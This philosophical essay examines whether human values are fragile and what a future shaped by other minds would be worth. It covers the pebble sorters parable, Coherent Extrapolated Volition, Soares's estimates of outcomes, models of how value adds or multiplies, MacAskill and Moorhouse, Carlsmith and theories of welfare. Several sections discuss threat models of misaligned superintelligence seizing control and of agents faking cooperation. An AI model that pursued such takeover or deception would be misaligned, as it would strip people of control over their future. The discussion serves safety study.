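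A heap is correct when its number of pebbles is prime, a standard that the sorters all apply but have never managed to state. Heaps of 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103) are therefore incorrect. The sorters have made real progress by this standard, although some of their philosophers, the Heap Relativists, claim that opinion about heaps just wanders over time and that every age calls the past incorrect for differing from it. The Heap Relativists are wrong because 91 was never prime, even when everyone admired Biko's heap.

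They then decide to build an artificial intelligence. Most of them see no danger, because they think a mind the size of a planet could hardly be stupid enough to consider a heap of 8 correct. They say that even if Biko had built a machine to produce heaps of 91, it would have noticed its error as it grew smarter and switched to 101 or 103. Such a machine would certainly know that 91 is divisible by 7, but it would have no more reason to care than humans do. We understand prime numbers, and none of us feels a duty to scatter a heap of eight pebbles.

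A reader of the parable objected that an intelligent machine would soon realise that the sorters were talking about primes, so the sorters would only need to tell it to build correct heaps. That would work if they could make the machine want to do what they meant, but they don't try to. They throw algorithms together at random until some kind of intelligence appears, and trust it to do the rest. The parable gives a reason to doubt this approach, but it leaves open whether careful builders could pass their values on.

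Another objection is that rational sorters would notice how arbitrary their passion was and drop it, as people sometimes collect stamps for years and then decide it was pointless. But a collector usually gives up stamps because they bore him or because he would like to see more of his friends, so he is judging one interest by others. The sorters think that eating, mating and working are justified only because they serve pebble sorting, so they have nothing else to judge sorting by.

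The parable makes morality look simpler than it is in one respect. A single property explains all the sorters' intuitions, and anyone can settle an argument about 1,957 by laying out two smaller heaps. If human morality is the enormous computation that Yudkowsky describes, there may be no such short proof, and two people might be running slightly different computations without knowing it.

### Passing on the question and not the answers

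In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Soares argues against locking in present values by asking readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to fix their morals forever. He thinks a small group may have to use powerful artificial intelligence to prevent a catastrophe. If so, he wants that group to make the world safe and then hand the larger decisions to some process that leaves room for moral growth.

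Yudkowsky distinguishes "human", meaning what we are, from "humane", meaning what we wish we were. He wants the future to inherit humane values, not whatever humans happen to want. Like the appraiser relativist, he doesn't accuse a paperclip maximiser of an intellectual mistake.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) made an early proposal for putting this into practice. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. There is a clear sense in which Fred wants box B, since he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. He proposed that a superintelligent machine should work out the volition of all humanity and act on the parts where people's wishes agree.

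The machine would have to imagine people who knew more, as Fred would if he looked inside the boxes. They would also have thought for longer, perhaps finding a simpler way to get what they wanted, and be closer to the people they wish to be. In another example, Fred wants to kill a man called Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. In fact, Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his hatred. A Fred who had outgrown it would be horrified by the plan, so the machine should not count the killing as something Fred wants. The machine would also imagine people growing up together and influencing one another, because someone who made all their decisions alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to what humanity could become.

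Three things limit how far the machine may rely on its results. The first is spread, which is high when nobody can predict what a person would come to want. The second is muddle, or contradictory wishes, as when a man would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. The third is distance, which measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present-day person. At long distance, that person would find the wish incomprehensible.

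Agreement depends on how strong and settled people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. The machine should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons no one now could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake that exists. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and do no harm.

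The proposal would let machines act on an extrapolation of what people want even when those people disagree, which Yudkowsky would not allow humans to do to each other. He says that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that should settle the matter, because humans extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives to help them.

In the comments under *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, a critic argued that nobody can hand the future to a neutral process, because none exists. People who reflect from different starting points, or by different methods, may settle on different values. Someone has to choose the method, and the standards for that choice are also human preferences. The critic didn't mind this and only wanted supporters of the plan to stop calling it impartial. A defender compared morality to the rules of chess, since two people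 can hold different beliefs about the rules and still be talking about the same game. He expected reflection to bring people together on questions such as slavery, while differences such as a preference for chocolate or vanilla could remain because people can lead different lives.

The comparison with chess helps only if people share the same moral rules. Someone who says that a bishop moves like a knight has broken a rule that both players accept. It is less clear that a person who ranks loyalty above fairness has broken any rule that everyone accepts, or would accept after enough thought.

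### Soares's guesses about humans, aliens and machines

In another essay, from October 2022, Soares welcomes a future stranger than most people would consider. He hopes that humans will build conscious minds in silicon with desires of their own, raise children whose values astonish their parents, and meet aliens who change our idea of what is good. He regards this openness as itself a human value. A human can care about beings who care nothing for humans, just as a citizen can sincerely prefer that nobody favour their own nation.

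Yudkowsky thinks we can be open to strange minds without averaging everyone's goals. He imagines a species of ant-people who would gladly kill us and lay eggs in our corpses, and who refrain only because we are well defended. He would still wish them well and trade with them. But if they were about to wipe out a defenceless species, he would not give up any of his concern for the victims to meet the ant-people halfway.

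The essay gives Soares's 2022 guesses about how good different futures would be. He calls the numbers rough and unstable, and expects he would find some of them inconsistent if he thought about them for longer. He stated them as odds over seven grades of outcome. The table converts to percentages his odds for a humanity that never builds superintelligence, a condition he considers very unrealistic.

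| Outcome | Humans undisturbed by aliens | Aliens may take over |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95 percent of the possible value | 14 | 3 |
| Less than that, but as good as filling space with much improved human lives | 68 | 15 |
| As good as filling space with fairly happy lives of today's kind | 3 | 21 |
| No worse than empty space, with much conscious experience | 7 | 15 |
| No worse than empty space, with little or no experience | 7 | 42 |
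| Worse than empty space | 1 | 3 |
| About as bad as physically possible | close to 0 | close to 0 |

The two columns differ because Soares gives humans without superintelligence only a 20 percent chance of keeping control of their part of the universe. He gives evolved aliens a 50 percent chance of taking it, and gives artificial minds that escaped their alien makers a 30 percent chance.

Yudkowsky is more favourable to aliens than *Value is Fragile* might suggest. He guesses that a randomly chosen evolved species, with a superintelligence that served its goals, would produce something much better than an empty universe. He also guesses that more such species would be "brethren", with goals we could celebrate, than would resemble paperclip maximisers. But he puts the odds that many advanced alien species are conscious at only 1 to 2 or 1 to 3, and adds a one in four chance that his whole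 way of thinking about consciousness contains a huge mistake. He still thinks a typical alien future would be worth far less than one run by unaided humans.

In Soares's ranking, a superintelligence that did not share its makers' aims comes last. Selection for leaving descendants shaped other evolved minds as it shaped ours, so some of their values may overlap with human ones. Soares expects much less overlap in minds that people build as fast as they can by rewarding intelligence. He was about 90 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such superintelligences would be conscious. By his estimate, losing control to machines would usually leave a universe without familiar values or anyone to enjoy unfamiliar ones.

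All these guesses about other species are based on a sample of one, as Soares says. He also allows that evolved aliens could turn out no better than paperclip maximisers.

### Gradual loss and sudden loss

Many people who would fight a sudden takeover by alien minds feel relaxed about values changing slowly over thousands of years. Vladimir Nesov, a writer in Yudkowsky's circle, calls this attitude "value deathism". People who see no way to avoid death often persuade themselves that death is good, and he thinks people who see no way to avoid value drift similarly persuade themselves that drift is good. He says that how hard something is to prevent has no bearing on whether it is a loss.

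Nesov argues that a future controlled by agents with other values will not be the best one by our standard, whether those agents arrive overnight or through many small changes. If the founders in the earlier calculation care only about the final state, it makes no difference to them whether 92 percent of their values were lost in one night or over fifty generations. Gradual change has practical advantages, such as time to notice and respond, but these help only if people use them.

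One reply to Nesov was that such a future is worse from the original viewpoint but better from the new one. Under Yudkowsky's metaethics, the answer to this is that V_1 remains the standard for judging the future.

A more serious difficulty is that the founders may care about how values change as well as where they end up. If they want their descendants to think freely and follow good arguments wherever they lead, they could prefer a future reached that way to one in which every founding value had survived by force. Nesov's argument would not apply to such a future, because change that the founders would endorse on reflection is not value drift. He also allows that a stable guardian could let many agents with changing values live under its protection, if that would make the future better. He objects to change that nobody guides, but it is hard to tell in practice which kind of change is under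 way.

Yudkowsky and Soares restate the case for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument rests mainly on how developers train modern AI. Training selects systems for their behaviour, and many different preferences can produce the same behaviour. The book compares this with evolution, which selected human ancestors for reproducing and gave them a taste for sweetness. People now satisfy that taste with sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, which someone who knew only that evolution selects for reproduction would not have predicted.

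They therefore expect a mature artificial mind to have strange preferences that its makers neither chose nor foresaw, and they think it very unlikely that a world of flourishing people would be the best way to satisfy those preferences. Even if the machine hated no one, it would have other uses for the matter and energy that people need. Hanson answers that human descendants would also come to have values we did not choose.

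The change of emphasis makes the argument easier to test. The 2009 essay relied on claims about all possible minds, which nobody can survey, while the book relies partly on what training does to actual systems. The book's conclusion about value still assumes that strange preferences would produce little of value, and experiments on machines cannot establish that.

### Is the criterion of improvement found only in human brains?

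Yudkowsky compares changing one's values to designing a better mousetrap. An inventor may have to break an old design rule, guided by a further idea of what a good mousetrap is. If she gives up every rule, she ends up with a heap of wood shavings. He argues that values, too, can improve only if a higher value guides the change, and he says in *Value is Fragile* that this guide exists "in our brains, and our brains alone".

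This is the easiest of his premises to doubt. His own ratings suggest that an evolved alien species would probably feel something like pleasure and pain, and might well dislike repetition. Soares goes further, guessing that a universe run by aliens would be better than an empty one. If that is right, other species would share parts of the criterion, if they exist. Yudkowsky can still say that no other species is likely to have all of it. But then losing human values would not always leave "moral noise", and how much value remained would depend on who took over. Readers have drawn a related objection from his story *Three Worlds Collide*, in which humans meet two alien species with moral codes of their own.

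Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that it looks like luck only because we judge evolution's path by the values it gave us. This removes the coincidence, but it also means a pebble sorter could write the same essay, correctly warning that any future not shaped by pebble-sorting values would contain almost no correct heaps. As with the two generations and their opposed standards, neither version of the essay gives the other side a reason to switch values.

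Moral realists reject the premise for another reason. If there are moral truths that any careful thinker can find, the criterion doesn't belong to human brains any more than arithmetic does. Yudkowsky would answer with Biko's machine, which understands why 91 is incorrect but keeps building heaps of 91. That answer defends only the weaker premise that few minds are motivated to follow the criterion, even if many know it. The argument for carrying values forward needs only this weaker premise, which an externalist about moral motivation can accept but an internalist will not.

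It is also unclear whether "our brains" contain one criterion or many. A reader who accepted most of the essay remarked that humans differ a good deal from one another. He said that a future built on the combined values of all humanity might still horrify him, though less than paperclips would. Yudkowsky predicted that the horror would soon pass once the reader understood that future.

Yudkowsky's argument has a problem unless most human disagreements about values would disappear with enough knowledge and reflection, and several readers of his posts on ethics have said that he never argued for this. If the disagreements would remain, human standards might differ in essential parts. Most futures run by humans would then be nearly worthless by any particular person's standard, and keeping humans in control would protect much less than he supposes. Alternatively, people with different standards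 might still build futures that they could all value, in which case worth can survive more variation than the word "fragile" suggests.

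## How much is lost when values differ a little

Whether a future with slightly different values could still be good depends on how the parts of a future combine to make it better or worse. Suppose there are ten dimensions of value, such as happiness, freedom, friendship and knowledge, and a future reaches 80 percent of the best possible level on each. If value is additive and the dimensions count equally, the future's score is their average, 80 percent. If value is multiplicative, the score is their product,

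$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$$

or about 11 percent. Other futures show the same contrast.

| Levels on the ten dimensions | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 80 percent | 80 percent | 11 percent |
| One at 100 percent, nine at 80 percent | 82 percent | 13 percent |
| Nine at 100 percent, one at 10 percent | 91 percent | 10 percent |
| Nine at 100 percent, one at 0 | 90 percent | 0 |

Yudkowsky claims that losing one part of human values can ruin everything. His claim concerns futures like the one in the bottom row, and it holds only if value is multiplicative or close to it. If value were additive, descendants who lost one value in ten would keep 90 percent of what mattered.

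Neither adding nor multiplying fits everything people care about. Music and sport seem to add, since losing sport would make a world a little worse without making its music less valuable. Discovery and consciousness seem to multiply, because discoveries that nobody experiences may be worth nothing. The product also depends on how finely someone divides the dimensions. Splitting friendship, at 80 percent, into affection and loyalty, each at 80 percent, lowers its contribution from 0.8 to 0.64 although nothing in the world has changed. The figure of 11 percent therefore illustrates how small shortfalls can compound and is not an estimate for any real future.

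### A wonderful future with a low score

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that value is often closer to a product. They score futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is 1. They define other scores by comparison with gambles, so a future scores 0.4 if having it for certain is as good as a 40 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 60 percent chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it scores at least 0.5 and a "eutopia", or good place, if it scores at least 0.9.

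Low scores on this scale are surprising. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion wonderfully happy people, free to do almost anything that harms no one, on an Earth restored to nature. Scoring it below 0.5 means preferring a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction, which they admit is not intuitive.

They still think common-sense utopia could fall below half, because its people could be badly wrong about something without noticing. It might be far too small, since a galaxy of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times as much as one solar system's, and people who are already happy may see no need for more. Its people might treat digital minds as property, or they might give each one a vote and soon be outnumbered, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. They might also fill the world with blissful minds that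 learn nothing and love no one, which would delight a hedonist but seem almost worthless to someone who prizes knowledge and friendship. Often, every available choice would be risky on at least one reasonable view.

The long acceptance of slavery gives this some support, since even its victims did not always see it as wrong. People with very different outlooks also regard the present as a catastrophe. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and people who care about animals point to the tens of billions living in misery on farms.

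Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how rare great futures could be with a model in which a future's value is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected value is 2⁻ᴺ, or about 0.03 for five factors. In the five-factor case, a future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034 and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. Only about 1.5 percent of futures score at least 0.24, half the 99.9th-percentile score.

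This result depends heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also choose its population wisely. If the five factors always took the same value, about 13 percent of futures would reach at least half the score of the future at the 99.9th percentile, a much larger share than if the factors were independent.

In another example from the same work, MacAskill and Moorhouse list six factors that average 0.78 but multiply to only 0.021, because one of them is 0.03. Raising that factor to 0.9 would increase the product to 0.64. On a multiplicative view, someone deciding which values to pass on should worry most about the one their descendants are most likely to neglect.

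### Moral views that are hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if very few futures count as mostly great by its standard, say fewer than 1 in 100, unless people deliberately aim for the best outcome. A view is "easygoing" if many futures count as mostly great. They argue that most plausible views are fussy, for reasons that don't depend on the model of independent factors.

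On a linear view with no upper bound, of which total utilitarianism is the standard example, twice the resources, equally well used, produce twice the value. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Filling the other galaxies would not guarantee a near-best outcome either, because the best use of matter may be far better than an ordinary good use. As evidence, Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak support, because intensity is not the same as value and human experience may reveal little about what other minds could feel.

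A bounded view puts a ceiling on value. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. The value curve is almost straight over such a small range, so the view is linear in practice. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, a common-sense utopia could come close to it. Much then depends on whether goods and bads are counted separately or together.

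A simple formula shows why. Measure goods in units of one common-sense utopia around one star, measure bads in units of equal weight, and let

$$v(x) = \frac{x}{1+|x|}$$

so that one common-sense utopia scores 0.5 and no quantity of goods can score more than 1. Now suppose that a civilisation spreads to 10²² stars and fills all but one of the star systems with good lives and the last with misery. If the bads are subtracted first, the score is v(g − b), which is almost exactly 1. If goods and bads count separately, it is v(g) + v(−b), or about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With ten miserable star systems, the separate score falls to about 0.09. Someone who holds the separate view can be satisfied only by a future with almost no bads at all.

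Counting goods and bads together gives an easygoing view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it hard to believe. On this view, a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by enough galaxies of good lives, would score 0. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise the score to 0.5.

Fussy views have equally strange consequences. On a linear view, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and a 99.999 percent chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds that harder to accept than the sudden jump has a reason to keep an easygoing view.

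Someone who is unsure which view is right could average the scores. Suppose she gives equal weight to three views: an unbounded one, on which common-sense utopia scores 0.0001, and two bounded ones, on each of which it scores 0.8. The average is about 0.53. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the gap should probably count for more on the unbounded view, which would lower the average. They show that the choice between a cautious plan and a risky one can depend on how the views are compared. The cautious plan probably leads to common-sense utopia, while the risky one has a 70 percent chance of eutopia and a 10 percent chance of dystopia.

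A future with a low score can still contain much that is good. One participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that our own world, without its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. The perfect society that scores one 20-billionth still contains a galaxy of flourishing lives. *No Easy Eutopia* therefore supports the claim that slightly different values could forfeit most of what was possible, but it gives much less support to Yudkowsky's stronger claim that what remained would be almost worthless.

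### Agreement and trade

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines whether people will come to agree on the good and be motivated to pursue it.

People's agreement about values today is weak evidence that they will agree in the future. They agree on the value of health and money partly because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, a hedonist and someone who thinks wellbeing means getting what you want would improve lives in different directions. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may not have had time to diverge. Similarly, two walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still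 close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

Some past agreement came from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the United States government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Greater wealth might make people more altruistic, because they run out of things to want for themselves. Forethought finds little sign of this so far. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 percent of that income. Some desires, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival, may also grow with wealth.

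Advice from superintelligent machines could clear up factual mistakes, but people might not act on it. A man buying his partner a birthday present may suspect that centuries of ethical reflection would persuade him to spend the money on strangers, and buy the present anyway. Even two committed classical utilitarians would still need to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If there are no moral facts, it is hard to see what would lead them to the same answer.

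Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought compare three possibilities: no two kinds of mind would converge on the same values, humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or artificial minds, or all of them would broadly converge. Yudkowsky's hopes for humanity fit the second possibility, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is less likely than the other two. They argue that shared human nature is too weak to guide everyone to the same tiny target. Anything strong enough to do so, such as the force of the arguments or the felt goodness of certain experiences, would probably influence other minds as well. This reasoning depends on the target being tiny, since shared human nature might be enough to guide everyone to a somewhat larger one.

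Trade could help even if only a minority aims at the good. Suppose most people would be content with a common-sense utopia, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as many happy lives as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the utilitarians, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also use the same resources to create something they both value, such as beings who are blissful and wise.

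Trade can work worst between people whose values look most alike. For example, Annie and Bob both want to devote the universe to worship, but of different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob would each find it easier to bargain with Claudia than with each other, because no act of worship serves both gods. A small difference in values can therefore cause a greater loss than a large one if it makes people want the same resources for conflicting uses.

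Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her what she wants. On views that give great weight to bad outcomes, carrying out even a few such threats could eliminate most of the future's value. Trade could also fail if a few people held all the power or a majority banned what a minority valued most.

Forethought expects trade to secure a mostly great future on bounded views if people can prevent such threats and some of those with power hold the right values. It is less hopeful about linear views, since groups that each want nearly all resources for one very specific purpose have little to offer one another. MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 percent of its potential. He raised this to nearly 10 percent because of these arguments, and later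 settled on 5 to 10 percent.

Such estimates affect priorities. If humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and would then achieve 10 percent of the value of the best feasible future, removing all risk to survival would add 2 percent of that value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 percent. MacAskill allows that improving surviving futures may be much harder than preventing catastrophe.

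### If other people's values are slightly wrong too

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws an uncomfortable conclusion from fragility in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). The title refers to a refusal to trust anyone else with the future, much as an atheist does not trust God with it. The argument can be set out in three steps:

1. If an agent optimises the universe as hard as it can for slightly wrong values, the result will be almost worthless.
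2. Other people's values differ at least slightly from mine, even after reflection.
3. So a universe optimised by almost anyone else would be almost worthless to me.

The reasoning behind the first step is known as extremal Goodhart. Two standards that agree on familiar cases may diverge when a powerful agent searches every possible arrangement of matter for the one that scores highest. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share several stations before heading to opposite ends of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity, but taking utilitarianism to its extreme might mean filling the universe with drugged rats, while taking the religious system to its extreme might mean filling it with people singing hymns inside giant jewels.

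For the second step, Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would welcome futures that Yudkowsky considers ruined, such as endless repetition of the best experience or a life of pleasant illusions. Classical utilitarians share a great deal with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, but classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even classical utilitarians might split into factions with slightly different definitions of pleasure. Yudkowsky says that reality corrects an artificial mind's false beliefs but nothing similar corrects its values, and Carlsmith replies that the same is true of people.

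The argument extends to one's own future self. Reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion might change a person's values a little. If every small difference in values is disastrous, she should want her present self to rule the universe and should distrust the person she will be tomorrow. Carlsmith makes clear that Yudkowsky does not believe this, but thinks Yudkowsky's assumptions push in that direction. Yudkowsky's standard already allows for changes caused by a good argument in the book, but not for those caused by indigestion.

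None of this refutes fragility, since someone can accept both premises and conclude that most humans are paperclip maximisers from one another's point of view. But fragility then applies much more widely than Yudkowsky intended, and it no longer gives a reason to single out humanity.

Anyone who is confident that a friend's ideal future would be good must reject one of the premises. Rejecting the second means assuming that values converge after reflection, which Carlsmith and several of Yudkowsky's readers consider undefended. Rejecting the first also weakens the case against artificial minds, because the outcome then depends on how far, and in what way, their values differ from ours. Carlsmith thinks many humans would produce futures far better than paperclips.

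Forethought argues that even someone who takes this conclusion seriously has a reason not to grab power, though the conclusion seems to recommend it. Suppose that values never converge and that a person with a billionth of the world's power increases it a hundredfold. The future would gain less than a millionth of the value it would have if she controlled everything. If values do converge broadly, ordinary efforts to help humanity survive or decide well could plausibly achieve more than that, so she has reason to act as though they converge.

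### Broad basins and limited optimisers

Some small differences in values do much more damage than others. Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes a whole value. Carlsmith, crediting the researcher Katja Grace, calls this a rather specific kind of change. Human values might instead be like a broad basin, in which a person can move some way from the centre without losing much.

Suppose the founders of a society have 100 units of effort to divide between friendship, f, and knowledge, k, and judge the result by √(fk). They do best with an even split, which scores 50. The table shows how the founders would score rulers with other aims.

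| What the rulers maximise | Friendship | Knowledge | Founders' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| f^0.6 × k^0.4 | 60 | 40 | 49 |
| f^0.8 × k^0.2 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.51f + 0.49k | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51f + 0.49k, but no more than 10 units from an even split | 60 | 40 | 49 |

Rulers who give friendship four times the weight of knowledge still achieve 80 percent of the best score, while rulers whose weights are almost exactly right score zero if they add where the founders multiply. A difference in how values are combined can therefore lose far more than a difference in their weights.

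Many human disagreements, such as how to balance loyalty against fairness, look like differences in weight. A hedonist who values knowledge only as a source of pleasure disagrees about something more basic. Some standards are hardly fragile. A person who cares only about preventing suffering would be as content with a universe of paperclips as with an empty one.

"Basin" can also mean that people with many different starting values would reach the same ones on reflection, as streams run into one lake. Forethought's doubts about convergence count against this idea, but even if those doubts are right, people who end up with different values might still like one another's futures.

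The last row of the table suggests another reply, which is that the same rulers do little harm if something stops them from going to extremes. Carlsmith thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining any agent as dictator of the universe. People have never shared a single set of values, but they have lived together with the help of laws, checks and balances, and limits on what anyone can do alone.

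A reader of Carlsmith's essay adds that if more beings with different values always made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. Yet he doubts that he would be better off on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion. He grants that newcomers could be dangerous if they were warlike or banded together against humans.

Dividing power does not guarantee a good outcome. Carlsmith imagines a universe shared by agents that care only about staples, thumbtacks and other office supplies. They might trade peacefully and still produce nothing that humans value. Someone who cares about good things needs enough power to protect them, but does not need complete control.

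Fragility can also make conflict more likely. If a paperclip maximiser's future is worthless to humans, a human future is just as worthless to the maximiser, so each side has much to gain by seizing control. A reliable promise of a share for the loser would reduce that temptation, especially for agents that can get most of what they want from a small part of the universe.

### Living beside people who like paperclips

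*Being nicer than Clippy* (Carlsmith, 2024) argues that human ethics already contains a way to deal with different values. Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser. Carlsmith prefers joy, understanding, beauty and love to paperclips, but he doesn't regard people who like paperclips as a major problem if they are law-abiding and cooperative, since they can make paperclips at home. He does not claim that this ethic is fully worked out, or that other kinds of agent would adopt it.

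Drawing on Carlsmith, *The technology of liberalism* contrasts the utilitarian ideal of maximising welfare, whatever that takes, with the liberal ideal that everyone has a protected sphere, covering things like their body and property. Liberals accept whatever happens as long as nobody violates these spheres.

Tolerance of this kind does not make paperclips valuable. If humans gave half the galaxies to paperclip makers, roughly half the possible value would be lost on a linear view, but perhaps almost none on a bounded view. But if tolerance is one of the values people want to preserve, a future in which humans seized everything would also lack something important.

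In the comments under Carlsmith's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes lists reasons why such arrangements might not last. An agent that respects boundaries could lose to one that only pretends to. New weapons could make attack much easier than defence. An artificial mind that wanted allies could copy itself instead of cooperating with others, and it might be unable to prove that the code it showed them was really its own. Carl Shulman suggests that two artificial minds could solve this last problem by openly building a third to enforce their agreement, then handing over their resources to it a little at a time.

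Another reader doubts that anyone can say which boundaries count. Parents are allowed to make their children go to school but not to abuse them. He thinks the difference lies in the harm done, which people also dispute. He adds that if every being gets a protected sphere, someone could create huge numbers of the simplest beings that qualify.

Wei Dai, another commenter, argues for keeping power in human hands for now. If our descendants decided after long reflection that they should share the universe with artificial minds, they could still do so, but they might be unable to take back what they had already given away. Carlsmith replies that the programmers of a superintelligence could use the same argument to exclude the rest of humanity until they had finished reflecting. Dai thinks the cases differ because programmers who refused to share would provoke conflict with people who had no reason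 to trust them, and because small groups have a poor record of solving moral questions alone. He also sees a difference between taking power away from people and declining to give artificial minds power they don't yet have. That difference would matter less once artificial minds held power of their own, because refusing to share with them could then provoke the same kind of conflict.

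## Whether alien lives can be good without our values

Carlsmith's tolerance is about how humans should treat neighbours who want odd things. It leaves open whether those neighbours would live well, and whether a future containing only them could be a good one. One answer is that a future is good if the beings in it fare well, whatever they believe about the good. If w_i(x) is how well being i fares over its whole life in future x, the simplest version of this view ranks futures by

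$$V_W(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)$$

where the sum covers everyone who ever lives in x. Nothing in the formula refers to anyone's opinions, so the welfare view keeps a fixed standard of evaluation but drops the demand that the inhabitants share it.

By this standard, a future can be bad even if its inhabitants approve of it, whereas the relativist rule lets each age judge itself. A civilisation of contented torturers rates poorly because their victims' pain counts against it. So does a sect whose members spend their lives in agony because they believe pain purifies, at least if pain is bad for them.

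Someone still has to choose welfare as the standard, and a paperclip maximiser would not. A person who judges by welfare is relying on his own values, though on fewer of them than Yudkowsky thinks necessary. Yudkowsky could accept this standard and still expect alien futures to score low, arguing that rulers who don't care about welfare will rarely produce much of it. But welfare can arise when nobody intends it, as it did when natural selection produced animals that enjoy their lives.

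### Three theories and one alien life

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain determine how well a life goes. Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that a person's life goes well when they get what they want, even if they never find out that they got it. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them.

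Suppose an alien lives alone on the sea floor for 300 years, tending a reef. It feels mild, steady pleasure. Its one strong desire is that the reef outlive it, but a landslide buries the reef an hour after the alien dies.

A hedonist would call this a good life, since the landslide caused the alien no pain. A desire theorist would say the alien failed at the only thing it cared about, although it died happy. An objective-list theorist would consider three centuries without company a serious lack, but might give the alien some credit for its skilled work.

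None of these theorists needs to ask whether the alien accepts their theory, but they differ in how much they take from human life. The desire theorist judges the alien's life by the alien's own desires, while the hedonist assumes only that pleasure is good. The list theorist assumes several goods, and a long enough list would include most of what Yudkowsky wants the future to inherit. By that list, aliens could fare well without believing in our values, but only if they had nearly everything we value.

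### Contented beings without art or friendship

Imagine a species whose members bask in warm shallows, deeply content. They never make art or form friendships, and they don't want to. A hedonist and a desire theorist would say that these lives go well, but a list theorist would say that they lack important goods.

In *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, a moral anti-realist takes a stricter view, valuing the experiences of other beings only as far as they resemble human experience. A commenter asks him to imagine that someone invents love, friendship and humour in a species that has never known them. By the same rule, that species would judge the inventions worthless. The anti-realist accepts this, saying that humour happens to be valuable to humans and that a world where nobody valued it would be acceptable.

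The commenter's next example is harder to accept. By the same rule, aliens who had never felt anything like the pain of torture would see nothing bad in what a tortured human feels. An anti-realist can say that these aliens have different values but have made no factual mistake. But anyone who thinks the aliens are overlooking something important about the tortured human should worry about overlooking something in the basking species too.

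This doesn't show that the basking species lives as well as it could. A person might think its members have good lives and still prefer a future that also contained friendship. The members might even share that preference if they tried friendship.

### An agent that gets what it wants and feels nothing

A paperclip maximiser without consciousness is a problem for desire theorists. If getting what one wants is enough for a good life, then a maximiser that gets the paperclips it wants has a very good life.

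The same essay suggests testing this idea on an electrical switch with two positions, one labelled "pleasure" and the other "pain". Hardly anyone would care which position the switch was in. Yet if satisfying any built-in function counted as welfare, the easiest way to perfect the universe might be to fill it with switches set to "pleasure".

A desire theorist can answer that switches don't want anything, because wanting requires beliefs, plans and choices between aims. This requirement excludes the switch but not the maximiser, which plans better than any human. To exclude the maximiser, she could also require that the agent feel something. Or she could count only desires about the agent's own life, though she would then have to explain why a mother's wish for her children to thrive after her death counts.

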